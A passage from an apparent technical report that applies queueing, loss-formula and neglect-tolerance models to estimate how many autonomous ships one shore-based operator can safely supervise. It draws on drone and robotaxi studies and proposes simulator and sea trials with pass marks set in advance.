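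Traffic near a coast is mostly of the independent kind. Suppose each reference ship makes two calls an hour, even while an earlier call is waiting. Two ships then produce four calls an hour and a utilisation of 67 per cent, only slightly above the 60 per cent in the finite-source model. But the average wait rises from 3.3 minutes to 20, because one ship can now have several calls outstanding. With three ships, calls arrive as fast as the operator can complete them, and the backlog grows without limit.

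The truth probably lies between these results. An operator who is already helping a ship past one vessel may deal with the next as part of the same call, and a ship that has stopped to wait meets less traffic. An analyst should check the log to see how often a ship makes a second call before the operator has finished with the first. If this happens often, the finite-source model is too optimistic, and even two ships may be too many.

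### Adding an operator who does not notice every call

Both calculations assume that the operator notices each call at once. Nehme built a simulation that relaxes this assumption and also allows several kinds of call. The user specifies:

- the events that require the operator's attention, which can come from the vehicles, the surroundings or the operator's own decision to change a plan
- the times between events of each kind
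- the time the operator needs for each kind
- the order in which the operator handles waiting events

The simulation then plays out a mission thousands of times and records the waits, the operator's utilisation and the team's results.

Nehme modelled inattention as an added delay that depends on how busy the operator has recently been. The delay is shortest at moderate utilisation and longer at both extremes. This U-shaped curve is based on an old idea in psychology that people perform worst when they have far too little or too much to do.

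Nehme tested the model with 74 people, who each supervised five simulated vehicles over the internet for ten minutes. One group had five identical drones, and the other two had mixed teams of drones and underwater vehicles. Participants searched video images for objects such as cars and swimming pools, and steered the vehicles around danger areas that appeared without warning. Nehme measured inattention as the time between a danger area appearing across a vehicle's route and the participant's response. Avoiding danger areas was the highest priority, so a slow response was more likely to be an oversight than a choice.

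The results supported the upper end of the curve. In both mixed teams, participants who were busy 80 to 90 per cent of the time responded significantly more slowly than those who were busy 40 to 70 per cent of the time. The results did not clearly support the lower end, because responses at 30 to 40 per cent utilisation were slower than at moderate levels in one mixed team but faster than at 60 to 70 per cent in the other. There was too little data to draw any conclusion about utilisation below 30 per cent, the range that includes an operator with six reference ships at sea (about 7 per cent).

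Nehme used the simulation to reproduce an earlier experiment in which people supervised two, four, six or eight robots. Without the delays, the simulation overestimated how many objects the larger teams would collect and how busy their operators would be. Adding the delays reduced these errors, although the results for two robots remained too low. The improvement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Nehme chose the size of the delays to fit the results of the same experiment.

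Donmez and colleagues ran a better test, using a curve measured in the experiment with 74 people. Including this curve in the simulation made it more accurate at reproducing the experiment's results and at predicting the results of teams with a different mix of vehicles. This is good evidence that a queueing model of a centre whose operators are busy most of the time should include inattention.

A more serious weakness for ships is that Nehme's simulation produced less variation in waits than the experiment did. It used the same handling order for everyone and an average delay at each level of utilisation, while real participants differed in both. This matters much more for estimating how many ships will wait too long than for estimating the average wait, because the simulation will tend to leave out the longest waits.

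The simulated waits were also more sensitive to errors in service times than to errors in the times between events. A shore centre with a limited budget for measurement should therefore spend much of it on measuring how long interventions take.

### Where the 70 per cent rule comes from

Researchers often treat 70 per cent utilisation as the point beyond which an operator's performance suffers. Cummings and Mitchell, for example, write that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

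In *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis trace the figure to a 1978 study by Schmidt, who used air traffic control simulations and a queueing model. Schmidt found that the average delay to a task rose rapidly as utilisation increased from 65 to 75 per cent. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting cruise missiles performed significantly worse above 70 per cent utilisation, and a later study of people planning drone missions found a similar effect.

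The rise that Schmidt found need not reflect a limit on human ability, since a queue would produce the same kind of rise even if the operator worked perfectly at any load. With ten-minute calls that arrive independently, the average wait is 10 minutes at 50 per cent utilisation, 23 minutes at 70 per cent and 90 minutes at 90 per cent. The wait grows faster as utilisation increases, with no threshold at 70 per cent.

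Lee and colleagues also looked for the effect in their own experiment, in which 28 students set the speeds of incoming aircraft in a simplified control task, with short breaks between periods of continuous work. The chance of failing to prevent a collision rose steadily with utilisation, from about 28 per cent when the students had been busy a third of the time to 36 per cent when they had been busy nine-tenths of it. At 70 per cent utilisation it was 33 per cent, with no sudden deterioration. However, utilisation always rose with the time since the last break, so tiredness may explain the increase.

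Nehme's results fit the rule better. Participants busy 60 to 70 per cent of the time scored higher than those busy 70 to 80 per cent, and those busy 80 to 90 per cent scored lower still. But Nehme counted only time spent using the controls and left out monitoring, which can be most of the work with ships. The earlier routine of checking six ships every ten minutes would raise an operator's utilisation at sea from 7 to 27 per cent. Before a company applies the rule, it has to know what the original researchers counted as busy time.

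Together, the studies support 70 per cent as a rough ceiling, not a sharp threshold, for work that arrives in a steady stream. They provide little evidence about how many vehicles below that ceiling is best. When Nehme used the simulation to choose a team size, five drones met the 70 per cent limit, but four offered a better compromise between finding more objects and keeping waits short. Fourteen new participants then worked with four drones. The average wait fell by almost 20 seconds, with no significant change in the number of objects found.

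### Why the rule cannot be a safety limit for ships

In the earlier example of two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each, the operator had eight minutes to respond. The finite-source model shows how often a call would wait longer than that:

| Reference ships | Utilisation | Average wait | Calls that wait over 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 near the coast | 60% | 3.3 minutes | 15% |
| 3 near the coast | 79% | 8 minutes | 34% |
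| 6 at sea | 6.7% | 35 seconds | 2.6% |
| 64 at sea | 70% | 20 minutes | 53% |

A 70 per cent limit on utilisation would allow an operator to supervise 2 ships near the coast or 64 at sea. Utilisation would be fairly similar, but the average wait would be six times as long at sea because more ships can be ahead in the queue, even though individual calls do not take longer.

Even with six ships at sea, which use less than a tenth of the permitted workload, a call would wait more than eight minutes about once every four days of continuous operation. Most of these delays would be harmless, because few calls at sea have such a short deadline. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how often urgent calls come and what happens if nobody answers them, and utilisation measures neither.

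The effect of a 70 per cent limit also depends on the averaging period. Lee and colleagues point out that 70 per cent over 20 minutes could mean 14 minutes of work and a 6-minute break, or two shorter cycles of work and rest. A company could meet the limit over a whole voyage while overloading its operators near every port.

A company can still use the 70 per cent limit to check that operators will have time to rest and monitor their ships. For safety, it needs a different limit, such as no more than one urgent call in a thousand waiting past its deadline.

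### Which ship comes first

The order in which an operator answers calls can decide whether a ship gets help in time. Suppose three ships call within five minutes:

- At 12:00, one reports a cooling fault. It needs 20 minutes of work, and the operator can start at any time before 14:00.
- At 12:02, another asks for a decision on a route around bad weather. It needs 10 minutes, and the operator must start by 12:50.
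- At 12:05, a third reports a vessel on a collision course. It needs 10 minutes, and the operator must start by 12:13.

| Order | Cooling fault | Weather route | Collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | starts 12:00 | starts 12:20 | starts 12:30, 17 minutes late |
| Most urgent first, without interruptions | starts 12:00 | starts 12:30 | starts 12:20, 7 minutes late |
| Most urgent first, with interruptions | starts 12:00, resumes 12:25 | starts 12:15 | starts 12:05 |

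The third ship gets help in time only if the operator can interrupt work on the cooling fault. Putting the most urgent call at the front of the queue is not enough, because the operator is already working on that fault. In this example, the operator interrupts a call only when another would otherwise miss its deadline. If resuming work on the cooling fault takes two minutes, that work ends at 12:42 instead of 12:20, which does no harm.

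With either of the first two orders, calls wait an average of 14 minutes and 20 seconds before the operator starts on them. An analyst who looked only at averages would miss the difference between being 17 minutes late and being 7 minutes late.

Letting urgent calls interrupt other work helps most when urgent calls are rare. With six ships at sea, the operator is already busy when about one call in 18 arrives. If one call in ten is urgent and the operator can drop anything else, an urgent call has to wait only when another urgent call is in progress, which happens about once in 180 urgent calls. But if a fourth ship had called at 12:06 with another collision to avoid by 12:14, the operator could not have handled both urgent calls in time in any order, and one of the two ships would have needed another operator.

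The operator must also be able to tell which calls are urgent without opening each one, so a ship's software should send its estimated deadline with the call. If that estimate is wrong, putting urgent calls first can make matters worse, because a ship whose software underestimates the danger will go to the back of the queue.

Some queueing models include deadlines in a way that does not suit ships. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) models an operator who examines drone images in the order they arrive. It converts each deadline into a penalty that grows steadily with delay, then calculates how long the operator should spend on each image. With such a penalty, time saved on several minor calls could offset missing the deadline to avoid a collision.

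### Vessels that decide whether to wait

Letting vessels solve some problems themselves when the operator is busy can also shorten the queue. Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, tested this with five simulated boats that monitored water quality at 30 locations. They assumed that a boat that carried on without help would have a 90 per cent chance of failing if its battery was low, 40 per cent if the area was dangerous and 20 per cent if it might lose its connection.

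Each boat learned by trial and error whether to join the operator's queue or carry on alone. It received a reward for getting help, reduced for the expected wait. If it carried on alone, it received a smaller reward for succeeding and a penalty for failing. Over more than 4,000 practice missions, the boats learned to weigh the risk of failure against the length of the queue.

In 30 test missions, the boats spent up to 68 per cent less time idle than boats that always joined the queue and received help in the order they called. They also did better than boats that always joined while the operator took the shortest jobs first. Boats without information about the length of the queue waited considerably longer, because they could not determine when a risk was worth taking.

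Two features of the simulation favoured this approach. Problems arose at 93 per cent of the rate at which the operator could solve them, so each boat that stayed out of the queue substantially reduced delays. A failure also only took up more of the operator's time, which is why Raeissi and Farinelli accept some failures. But a cargo ship should not accept a 20 per cent chance of failing to avoid a collision to save its operator ten minutes.

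A safer version could still be useful at sea. If a ship's software could determine that the operator would be busy for the next ten minutes, the ship could slow down or change course while there was plenty of room, instead of waiting for an answer that might come too late. Such a manoeuvre would have to be available, and the company would have to test it as carefully as any other fallback.

### Sharing ships among several operators

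A centre can also let any free operator answer any ship. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) calculate how often such a pool would fail to help self-driving cars. In their scenario, a car joining a motorway requests a remote supervisor when it and another vehicle could both reach the merging point within the next few seconds. The supervisor then controls the car until it merges, which takes 30 seconds on average in their examples.

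The car cannot wait, so a request that finds every supervisor busy goes unanswered. If *a* is the arrival rate of requests divided by the rate at which one supervisor can complete them, and there are *k* supervisors, the share of requests that go unanswered is:

(aᵏ/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Engineers call this a loss formula. Hickert and colleagues require that requests arrive more slowly than one supervisor could handle them, but the formula does not need this condition because no backlog can build up. It therefore works for larger pools too.

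Suppose two reference ships near the coast share one operator and together make four calls an hour. Then *a* is 0.67, and the formula gives a loss of 40 per cent. If 20 such ships share ten operators, the ratio is the same but the loss is only 6.6 per cent, because all ten operators are unlikely to be busy at once. Reducing the loss to one call in a thousand would take 16 operators.

The formula assumes an endless stream of cars, so, like the simplest queue, it is too pessimistic for a small fleet. If a ship that is receiving help makes no further calls, the loss with ten operators is 4.2 per cent, and 14 operators are enough to bring it below 0.1 per cent. This is still far from one operator for every two or three ships.

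The assumption that calls cannot wait suits a ship that needs help within a minute or two, but most ships can wait longer. The formula counts a call as lost even if an operator becomes free 30 seconds later. A company could use the formula for urgent calls and a queueing model for the rest. If one call in ten were urgent and operators could interrupt other work to answer it, five operators would be enough to keep the loss of urgent calls from the 20 ships below one in a thousand. With ten-minute calls of all kinds, however, the company would still need at least seven operators to keep up with the total workload.

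Exponential service times are a rough approximation in both settings. Hickert and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential distribution allows some calls to take almost no time, which rarely happens in practice. This is not a serious problem for the loss formula, because its result depends on the average length of a call and not on how the lengths are distributed. The approximation matters more when ships wait in a queue.

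Pooling also requires any supervisor to be able to help any vehicle immediately. A motorway merge looks much the same everywhere, and the supervisor needs to know little about the car's journey. But an operator who takes over an unfamiliar ship in a narrow channel has to learn its position, its handling and the intentions of nearby vessels. If this adds five minutes to each ten-minute call, *a* rises by half, and the loss with ten operators and 20 ships rises from 6.6 per cent to 21 per cent. A centre may do better by giving each operator a few regular ships and sharing only the calls that the operator cannot answer in time.

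Hickert and colleagues found that preventing requests for help could achieve more than adding supervisors. When the self-driving cars already on the motorway made room for those joining it, far fewer merges needed supervision. Autonomous ships supervised from the same centre could exchange planned routes and avoid meeting in places where both would need help. They would have less influence over other traffic, which would still cause most encounters while autonomous ships remain rare.

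The assumption that calls are independent is the least likely to hold at sea. A pool of operators large enough for ordinary traffic may be far too small during a storm or after the loss of a satellite link.

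## Why averages mislead when quiet transits alternate with busy encounters

Between them, the fan-out and queueing models make five assumptions: that conditions stay the same, that the machines are similar, that they are independent of one another, that a neglected machine loses performance gradually, and that the operator is equally ready for every call. None of these holds for ships, but some of the failures matter far more than others. For the reference ship, allowing for changing conditions alone cuts the number of ships per operator from 23 to 5.

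### Twenty-three, sixteen or five ships

Crandall and colleagues predicted a robot's long-run performance from a single cycle of attention and neglect. They noted that this works only if the world is "stationary", meaning that one cycle is much like the next. But the reference ship's cycles last 15 hours when it is at sea and half an hour when it is near the coast.

The reference ship takes up an average of 4.3 per cent of its operator's time over a whole voyage. At that rate, 23 ships would fully occupy one operator, and 16 would take up 69 per cent of the operator's time, just within the 70 per cent rule. But a ship needs a third of the operator's time near the coast and only a ninetieth at sea. With two ships near the coast and 14 at sea, the work takes up 82 per cent of the operator's time. If one of the ships at sea then nears the coast, the total rises to 114 per cent.

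Suppose each ship is near the coast 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With N ships, the probability that exactly k of them are there together is:

N!/(k! × (N − k)!) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(N − k)

For 16 ships, this gives none near the coast 19 per cent of the time, one 33 per cent, two 27 per cent, and three or more 21 per cent.

| Ships | Average utilisation | Time with three or more near the coast |
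|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 22% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 26% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 43% | 7.0% |
| 16 | 69% | 21% |
| 23 | 100% | 41% |

If each ship spends its ten coastal hours in one stretch, an operator with 16 ships is overloaded about once a day, for about five hours at a time. Quiet hours before or after do not help, because the operator cannot deal with a collision risk in advance or put it off. To keep overload below 1 per cent of the time, an operator can supervise at most five ships. Overload would then occur about once every 17 days and last three and a half hours on average.

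Supervising 23 ships would fill one operator's time if the work could be spread evenly over the voyage. A company can use this figure for budgeting. With 230 ships, it needs an average of at least ten operators on duty. Limiting each operator to 16 ships keeps average utilisation within 70 per cent, a limit that researchers derived from work arriving in a steady stream. Limiting each operator to five keeps the work within one person's capacity at least 99 per cent of the time. Five is the closest of the three to a staffing number, but allowing overload 1 per cent of the time is a choice, and a call can still wait too long when the operator is not overloaded.

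The result also depends heavily on how much of their time ships spend near the coast. If that share rises from 10 to 20 per cent, average utilisation with five ships increases from 22 to 38 per cent, but the time spent overloaded increases almost sevenfold, to 5.8 per cent. Keeping overload below 1 per cent of the time would then allow only three ships.

### One coastal ship among several at sea

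An operator's ships are rarely all in the same phase, so the formulas for identical machines do not apply directly. Under Crandall and colleagues' rule for mixed teams, an operator with one ship near the coast can supervise only two more, because every vessel might need attention at once. Adding up average loads instead allows one coastal ship and 60 at sea, but neither result is a safe staffing number.

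The stricter rule checks whether the operator can handle calls from the other two ships within the 20 minutes that the coastal ship can usually run alone. If both of the others call just before the coastal ship, it waits 20 minutes, but it may have only eight minutes to avoid another vessel. In the finite-source queueing model, only 1 per cent of the coastal ship's calls wait more than eight minutes, but 16 per cent of calls from the two ships at sea do, because the coastal ship keeps the operator busy.

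With 60 ships at sea, about half of the coastal ship's calls wait more than eight minutes. The calculation also applies only when exactly one ship is near the coast, but a fleet of 61 reference ships would have about six there on average.

Ships may also differ in size, equipment and software, and there is little research on mixed teams. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviewed 35 non-military experiments in which one person supervised several robots. About 80 per cent of the experiments used only one type of robot. An analyst can account for these differences by giving each ship its own call rate, intervention time and deadline, but then no single formula gives the number of ships one person can supervise.

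### Replacing gradual decline with a deadline

A ship on a collision course shows no gradual loss of performance, so a performance threshold is a poor guide to how long it can be neglected. The reference ship's fan-out at sea ranged from 90 to 1, depending on the confidence required. A response deadline has to replace the threshold.

*Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted the fan-out approach to predict failures from moment to moment. People supervised simulated drones that suffered damage if they flew through hazard areas. The model used the time limits at each moment and a record of where the operator was looking to predict when the operator would fail to prevent damage. Alerting operators when the model predicted a failure halved the damage rate compared with giving no alerts.

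A shore centre could use the same idea to show an operator which ship is about to miss its deadline. This would help during a watch, but the company would still have to account for deadlines when deciding beforehand how many ships to assign to the operator.

### A separate calculation for each phase

A phase-based model replaces the voyage average with separate call rates, intervention times and deadlines for each phase. The analyst then has to:

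1. work out how often each mix of phases occurs, such as two ships near the coast and three at sea
2. calculate the number of calls in each mix, and the share that wait past their deadline
3. multiply these together and add up the results for all the mixes

In symbols, if p is the share of time in a mix, c is the number of calls per hour in that mix and w is the share of those calls that wait too long:

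late calls per hour = sum of (p × c × w) over all mixes

The analyst does this separately for sea and coastal calls, because their deadlines differ.

Suppose the reference ship's deadline is 8 minutes near the coast and 20 minutes at sea. These are the times available in the earlier head-on example, with both vessels making 15 knots, when the ship detects the other vessel at 6 miles and 12 miles respectively. Calls in both phases last 10 minutes on average, exponentially distributed as before, and the operator answers them in the order they arrive.

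Suppose an operator supervises five ships and one is near the coast. The other four are all at sea 66 per cent of the time, and 2 per cent of the coastal ship's calls then wait more than eight minutes. The share of calls that wait this long is 17 per cent when one other ship is also near the coast, which happens 29 per cent of the time. It is 36 per cent or more when at least two others are there, which happens the remaining 5 per cent of the time. The average share, weighted by the number of calls, is 7.7 per cent.

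| Ships | Coastal calls that wait over 8 minutes | One such call every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 6 days |
| 3 | 3.7% | 2 days |
| 5 | 7.7% | 14 hours |
| 16 | 32% | 75 minutes |

An operator with five ships is overloaded once every 17 days but keeps a coastal call waiting more than eight minutes about once every 14 hours. Almost four-fifths of these late calls come when no more than two ships are near the coast and the operator has enough time for all the work. A limit on overload therefore does not cover most of the calls that should worry a company.

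At sea, 2.9 per cent of calls wait more than 20 minutes, which happens about once every five days. The averages for the whole voyage show neither problem, since utilisation with five ships is only 22 per cent.

Most coastal calls will have deadlines longer than eight minutes. If only one in ten has a deadline that short, an urgent call will be late about once every six days. Letting operators interrupt routine work for urgent calls would reduce this rate further. A company can then decide what rate it will accept and choose the number of ships accordingly.

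The calculation assumes that each mix of phases lasts long enough for the queue to settle, which is reasonable when ships stay near the coast for hours and calls take minutes. It also uses the same average call length in both phases. If a port entry needs an hour of continuous attention, or if the ships follow a timetable, a simulation is more suitable because it can step through the planned voyages hour by hour and count the late calls directly.

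### An operator who has had little to do

All five ships are at sea at once 59 per cent of the time. These quiet spells last 18 hours on average, longer than two eight-hour watches, and calls during them come about three hours apart. The calculation so far assumes that the operator answers as quickly after a quiet spell as during a busy one.

In the simulator study *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, participants monitored one or three vessels and had either 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary, participants did worse with three vessels than with one, and the time available materially affected whether they took over successfully. They also did worse without decision support.

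This is rare evidence from ships instead of robots, and it suggests that even three vessels are too many when an operator has less than a minute. It is less informative about an operator who has eight minutes or one who has been on watch for hours.

The phase-based model can include readiness as a delay. Suppose an operator needs three minutes to understand the situation, about as long as the captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues needed in an emergency. A call with an eight-minute deadline can then wait only five minutes. With five ships, the share of coastal calls that wait too long rises from 7.7 to 10 per cent, or to 12 per cent if the operator needs five minutes.

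These increases are modest because the operator is free when most calls arrive. Failing to notice a call promptly is much worse. An operator who takes nine minutes to notice a call will miss an eight-minute deadline whether supervising one ship or five. A company therefore has to measure the delay in noticing calls separately for each phase, including after several quiet hours.

It can also warn operators before the work begins. *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022) proposes continuous risk assessment that would prompt operators to rebuild their understanding of a ship when its risk rises. The paper also proposes an algorithm that reallocates ships among several operators to match each person's workload. A second operator could then take over one of the coastal ships before a third ship arrived. These functions are only proposals, so their benefit is an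 assumption until trials measure it.

Porathe expects operators to lose skill when they seldom intervene. A delay in the model cannot represent this loss, because an operator may notice a call immediately and still choose the wrong turn.

### Ships that arrive together

The calculations so far treat each ship's arrival as independent. In practice, ships that need high water to enter a port wait for the same tide. A storm can hold several ships outside a port and release them all when it passes. A company's timetable may bring two ships to the same terminal on the same morning.

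Suppose an operator supervises two pairs of ships and a single ship, and the ships in each pair always reach and leave the coast together. Each ship still spends 10 per cent of its time there, so average utilisation remains 22 per cent. But three or more ships are now near the coast 2.8 per cent of the time, up from 0.9 per cent. Removing the single ship lowers this to exactly 1 per cent, so the operator can supervise four ships instead of five, with no margin. If all five ships always arrived and left together, the operator would be overloaded 10 per cent of the time.

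With 16 ships in eight pairs, the share of time the supervisor is overloaded falls from 21 to 19 per cent, because one person can still manage a single pair near the coast. But when two pairs are near the coast, the work is at least 147 per cent of what one person can do. An analyst should therefore report how severe the overload is as well as how often it occurs.

### Calls with a common cause

A shared failure can affect every ship at once, wherever each one is on its voyage. Something similar happened to Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. The cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, but the spike in requests created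 a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the area.

The confirmation procedure dated from the company's early operations and had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. At a later hearing, the company said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. A shore centre could have the same difficulty if coastguards and port authorities called while its operators were busy with the ships.

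Suppose an operator supervises five reference ships, and a lost satellite link or a faulty software update makes them all call at once. At ten minutes per call, the last ship waits 40 minutes, and only the first gets help within eight minutes. If this happens once a month, it adds 50 minutes of work, or about 0.1 per cent to the operator's utilisation, which is too little to notice in an annual average.

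Sharing operators does not solve the problem if the cause affects the whole fleet. If all 100 ships call at once, the twenty operators who share them still have five calls each. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, reports an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. At that rate, the 147,000 vehicles on the road in Boston at any moment would keep only about 31 operators busy. If an emergency meant that all those vehicles needed a remote driver at once, even all 19,072 operators would not be enough.

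Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, developed a way to staff a centre when requests arrive in large batches. In their setting, a single car creates each batch when its software simulates many possible futures and sends them to different people for advice. They proved that if the batches and the number of staff grow together, the backlog jumps with each batch and then drains, like water in a reservoir. A large centre is therefore no safer than a small one if its bursts of calls are proportionately larger.

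Disrupted satellite navigation is a likely source of such bursts at sea. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that, at the peak, nearly a quarter of all vessels in the region had disruptions within 24 hours. In a later episode, the maritime data company Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships in the Gulf in a day. Several ships on the same route could easily have needed help together, though not all of the affected ships were necessarily disrupted at the same moment.

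The errors can also spread between ships. According to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, a ship's tracking system broadcasts the false position to every vessel nearby. An experienced crew can check the position by radar or by looking at the shore. An operator ashore needs each ship's radar and cameras to make the same check, and has to do it for several ships at once.

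To allow for a common cause, an analyst can add bursts of calls to the phase-based simulation and check whether every ship can wait safely for its turn. If the last of five ships waits 40 minutes, it needs a fallback state that lasts at least that long. A company can also install software updates on a few ships at a time and give each operator ships in different regions. If jamming then affects five ships in the same strait, five operators can each help one immediately. But no operator gets to know the strait as well as someone who works there every day.

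### When helping one ship means moving another

Two ships that meet in a narrow channel are no longer independent, because the operator may have to slow one down before turning the other.

The stalled robotaxis in San Francisco had a similar problem. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That order is difficult to work out if the remote assistance system treats every car as a separate case. Answering calls in order, or even by deadline, does not work when the first problem can't be solved until the second is.

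Researchers have extended the neglect-tolerance model to robots that depend on each other. While one robot runs unattended, the operator spends some of the time controlling other robots so that their actions fit with the first robot's. The researchers call this occupied time (OT) and define coordination demand (CD) as its share of the neglect time:

CD = OT/NT

When CD is 0, the operator can use the whole neglect time for unrelated work. When it is 1, none is left.

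In a test of the measure, 14 people used two simulated robots to push a box. When participants steered both robots directly, they had no free time, and CD was 1. When they could set waypoints instead, CD fell, but it was higher for two different robots than for two identical ones. Ordinary fan-out counts the time spent on each robot but not the operator's need to alternate between them quickly enough to keep the box straight.

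For the reference ship near the coast, neglect time is 20 minutes. If the operator has to spend five of those minutes adjusting a second ship's speed so that the two can pass safely, CD is 0.25. The remaining 15 minutes are enough for one ten-minute call instead of two, so fan-out falls from three ships to two. If both ships need continuous steering at the same time, CD is 1, and each should have its own operator.

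Analysts can treat two ships in a channel as a single job, with its own call rate, duration and deadline. It may also be possible to automate the ships' coordination. In a second experiment, people searched a damaged building with three robots that made maps and three that carried cameras. When each mapping robot automatically followed a camera robot, the camera robots' coordination demand fell sharply. Participants also found slightly more victims, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

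In Hickert and colleagues' analysis, cars that only shared their planned paths reduced the need for supervision in proportion to their number, while cars that also made room for others reduced it by orders of magnitude. This suggests that a shipping company may reduce the need for supervision more by having one ship wait outside a channel until the other has left than by showing the operator both planned routes.

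### How far the models apply to ships

There is little direct evidence that one person can supervise several ships well. In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of this with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. None of the 35 experiments in Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski's review used ships, and most of those with a stated purpose involved search and rescue. A company therefore should not take call rates, response times or fan-out figures from this research. It can still apply the models' arithmetic to measurements from its own ships if it calculates each phase separately.

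In some respects, ships suit remote supervision better than the robots in these experiments. Rødseth and colleagues note that most merchant ships move slowly and have more room to manoeuvre than road vehicles, which gives an operator more time to understand a situation. Ships are also expensive enough to justify a well-staffed control centre.

If two ships approach head-on at 10 knots each and the autonomous ship detects the other at 12 miles, the operator has 30 minutes instead of 8. With five reference ships, earlier warning reduces the share of coastal calls that wait past the deadline from 7.7 to 1.1 per cent, or from one every 14 hours to one every four days. Utilisation is unchanged because the operator has just as many calls as before.

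Predictable routes also let an operator schedule some of the work. Suppose half of the coastal calls are routine confirmations that the operator can complete in advance or interrupt when something urgent happens. With the original eight-minute deadline, one of the remaining calls is late about every 41 hours. If the deadline is also extended to 30 minutes, the same operator with the same five ships has a late call about every 13 days instead of more than once a day.

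A company could also stagger its arrivals. If ten reference ships took turns so that exactly one was near the coast at any time, 4.8 per cent of coastal calls would wait more than eight minutes, a smaller share than with five ships arriving at random. But the operator would always have a coastal ship to look after, so 7.5 per cent of calls from ships at sea would wait more than 20 minutes, compared with 2.9 per cent for the five ships. One delayed ship could also put two ships near the coast at once.

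Traffic is the hardest part to schedule, because a company can plan when its ship will enter a channel but not what the people steering other vessels will do. Rødseth and colleagues consider those people's behaviour in complex situations generally impossible to predict, and give this as a reason to keep a human operator. The calls to the operator that are hardest to predict may therefore also have the shortest deadlines.

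## Testing a predicted number before relying on it

The phase-based model predicts that an operator with five reference ships will keep 7.7 per cent of coastal calls waiting more than eight minutes. This figure assumes particular call rates, ten-minute calls and an operator who notices every call immediately. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. A company can test them in a simulator, and then at sea with crews still on board, before it relies on the figure.

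### Setting the pass mark first

Before the first run, the company should write down the prediction and, separately, the worst result it would accept, because the prediction can be accurate and the service still poor. If one coastal call in ten has a deadline of eight minutes, the predicted 7.7 per cent means that an urgent call is late about once every six days. A company that would tolerate only one late urgent call a month has to reject five ships even if the trial matches the prediction exactly.

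The company should also decide how to treat an unclear result. MUNIN provisionally kept its hypothesis of six ships per operator after an inconclusive trial. For a decision about giving an operator more ships, it is safer to treat an unclear result as a fail until further runs settle it.

### Fleets of three, five and eight ships

A trial with only five ships shows how operators cope with five, but not how close they are to their limit. The company should also test a smaller and a larger fleet. For the reference ship, the model predicts:

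| Ships | Average utilisation | Coastal calls that wait over 8 minutes | One such call every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 3.7% | 2 days |
| 5 | 22% | 7.7% | 14 hours |
| 8 | 35% | 14% | 5 hours |

If as few calls are left waiting with eight ships as with three, probably either the simulated traffic is too light or the operators are getting help that the model leaves out. Utilisation never exceeds 35 per cent, half the 70 per cent ceiling, so all three fleets would pass a trial that measured only workload.

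The trial also has to be long enough. Suppose operators with five ships answer 100 coastal calls, and 8 of these wait too long. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3.5 to 15 per cent, which includes the predictions for all three fleets. With 31 late calls out of 400, the interval runs from about 5 to 11 per cent and includes only the prediction for five ships. Five ships take about 420 hours to make 400 coastal calls. The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest, because one long call can make several others late. The data should therefore come from many separate watches and several operators.

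Testing each mix of phases separately saves time. With two of the five ships near the coast, an operator gets about 3.5 coastal calls an hour, so seven operators working four hours each would answer about 100 of these calls. The analyst can compare the share of late calls with the 17 per cent the model predicts for this mix, repeat this for the other mixes, and combine the results as in the phase-based calculation.

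### Quiet watches and simultaneous encounters

Separate busy runs do not include the change from a quiet watch to a sudden encounter, so some runs have to last a full watch in which almost nothing happens. Towards the end, one ship should develop a problem that raises no alert and that the operator does not expect.

Each of these watches yields only one measurement. If operators notice the problem in time in all of 20 watches, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that they would miss no more than about one in seven such problems. Quiet hours cost less in normal service, with crews still on board, than in a simulator. The crew can stage a harmless fault and deal with any real one that the operator misses.

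Other runs should deliberately make calls coincide. Two ships might each meet another vessel head-on within the same minute, with eight minutes to respond. If each encounter takes ten minutes to handle, an operator who finishes the first before starting the second will start the second two minutes too late, so the run tests whether the operator can interrupt the first or hand over the second. Krogness describes Kongsberg Maritime's plan to pass simultaneous problems to another shore crew. This works only if that crew is free, so in some runs it should be busy too. In at least one run, all five ships should call at once, to check that the last ship's fallback state lasts the 40 minutes the ship may have to wait.

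The analyst should leave these staged coincidences out of the percentage of late calls, because they happen far more often in the trial than at sea.

### Recording the results and comparing them with the prediction

For every call, the system should log when:

- the problem began
- an alert appeared, if there was one
- the operator first attended to the ship
- the operator gave the command that resolved the problem
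- the operator was free again

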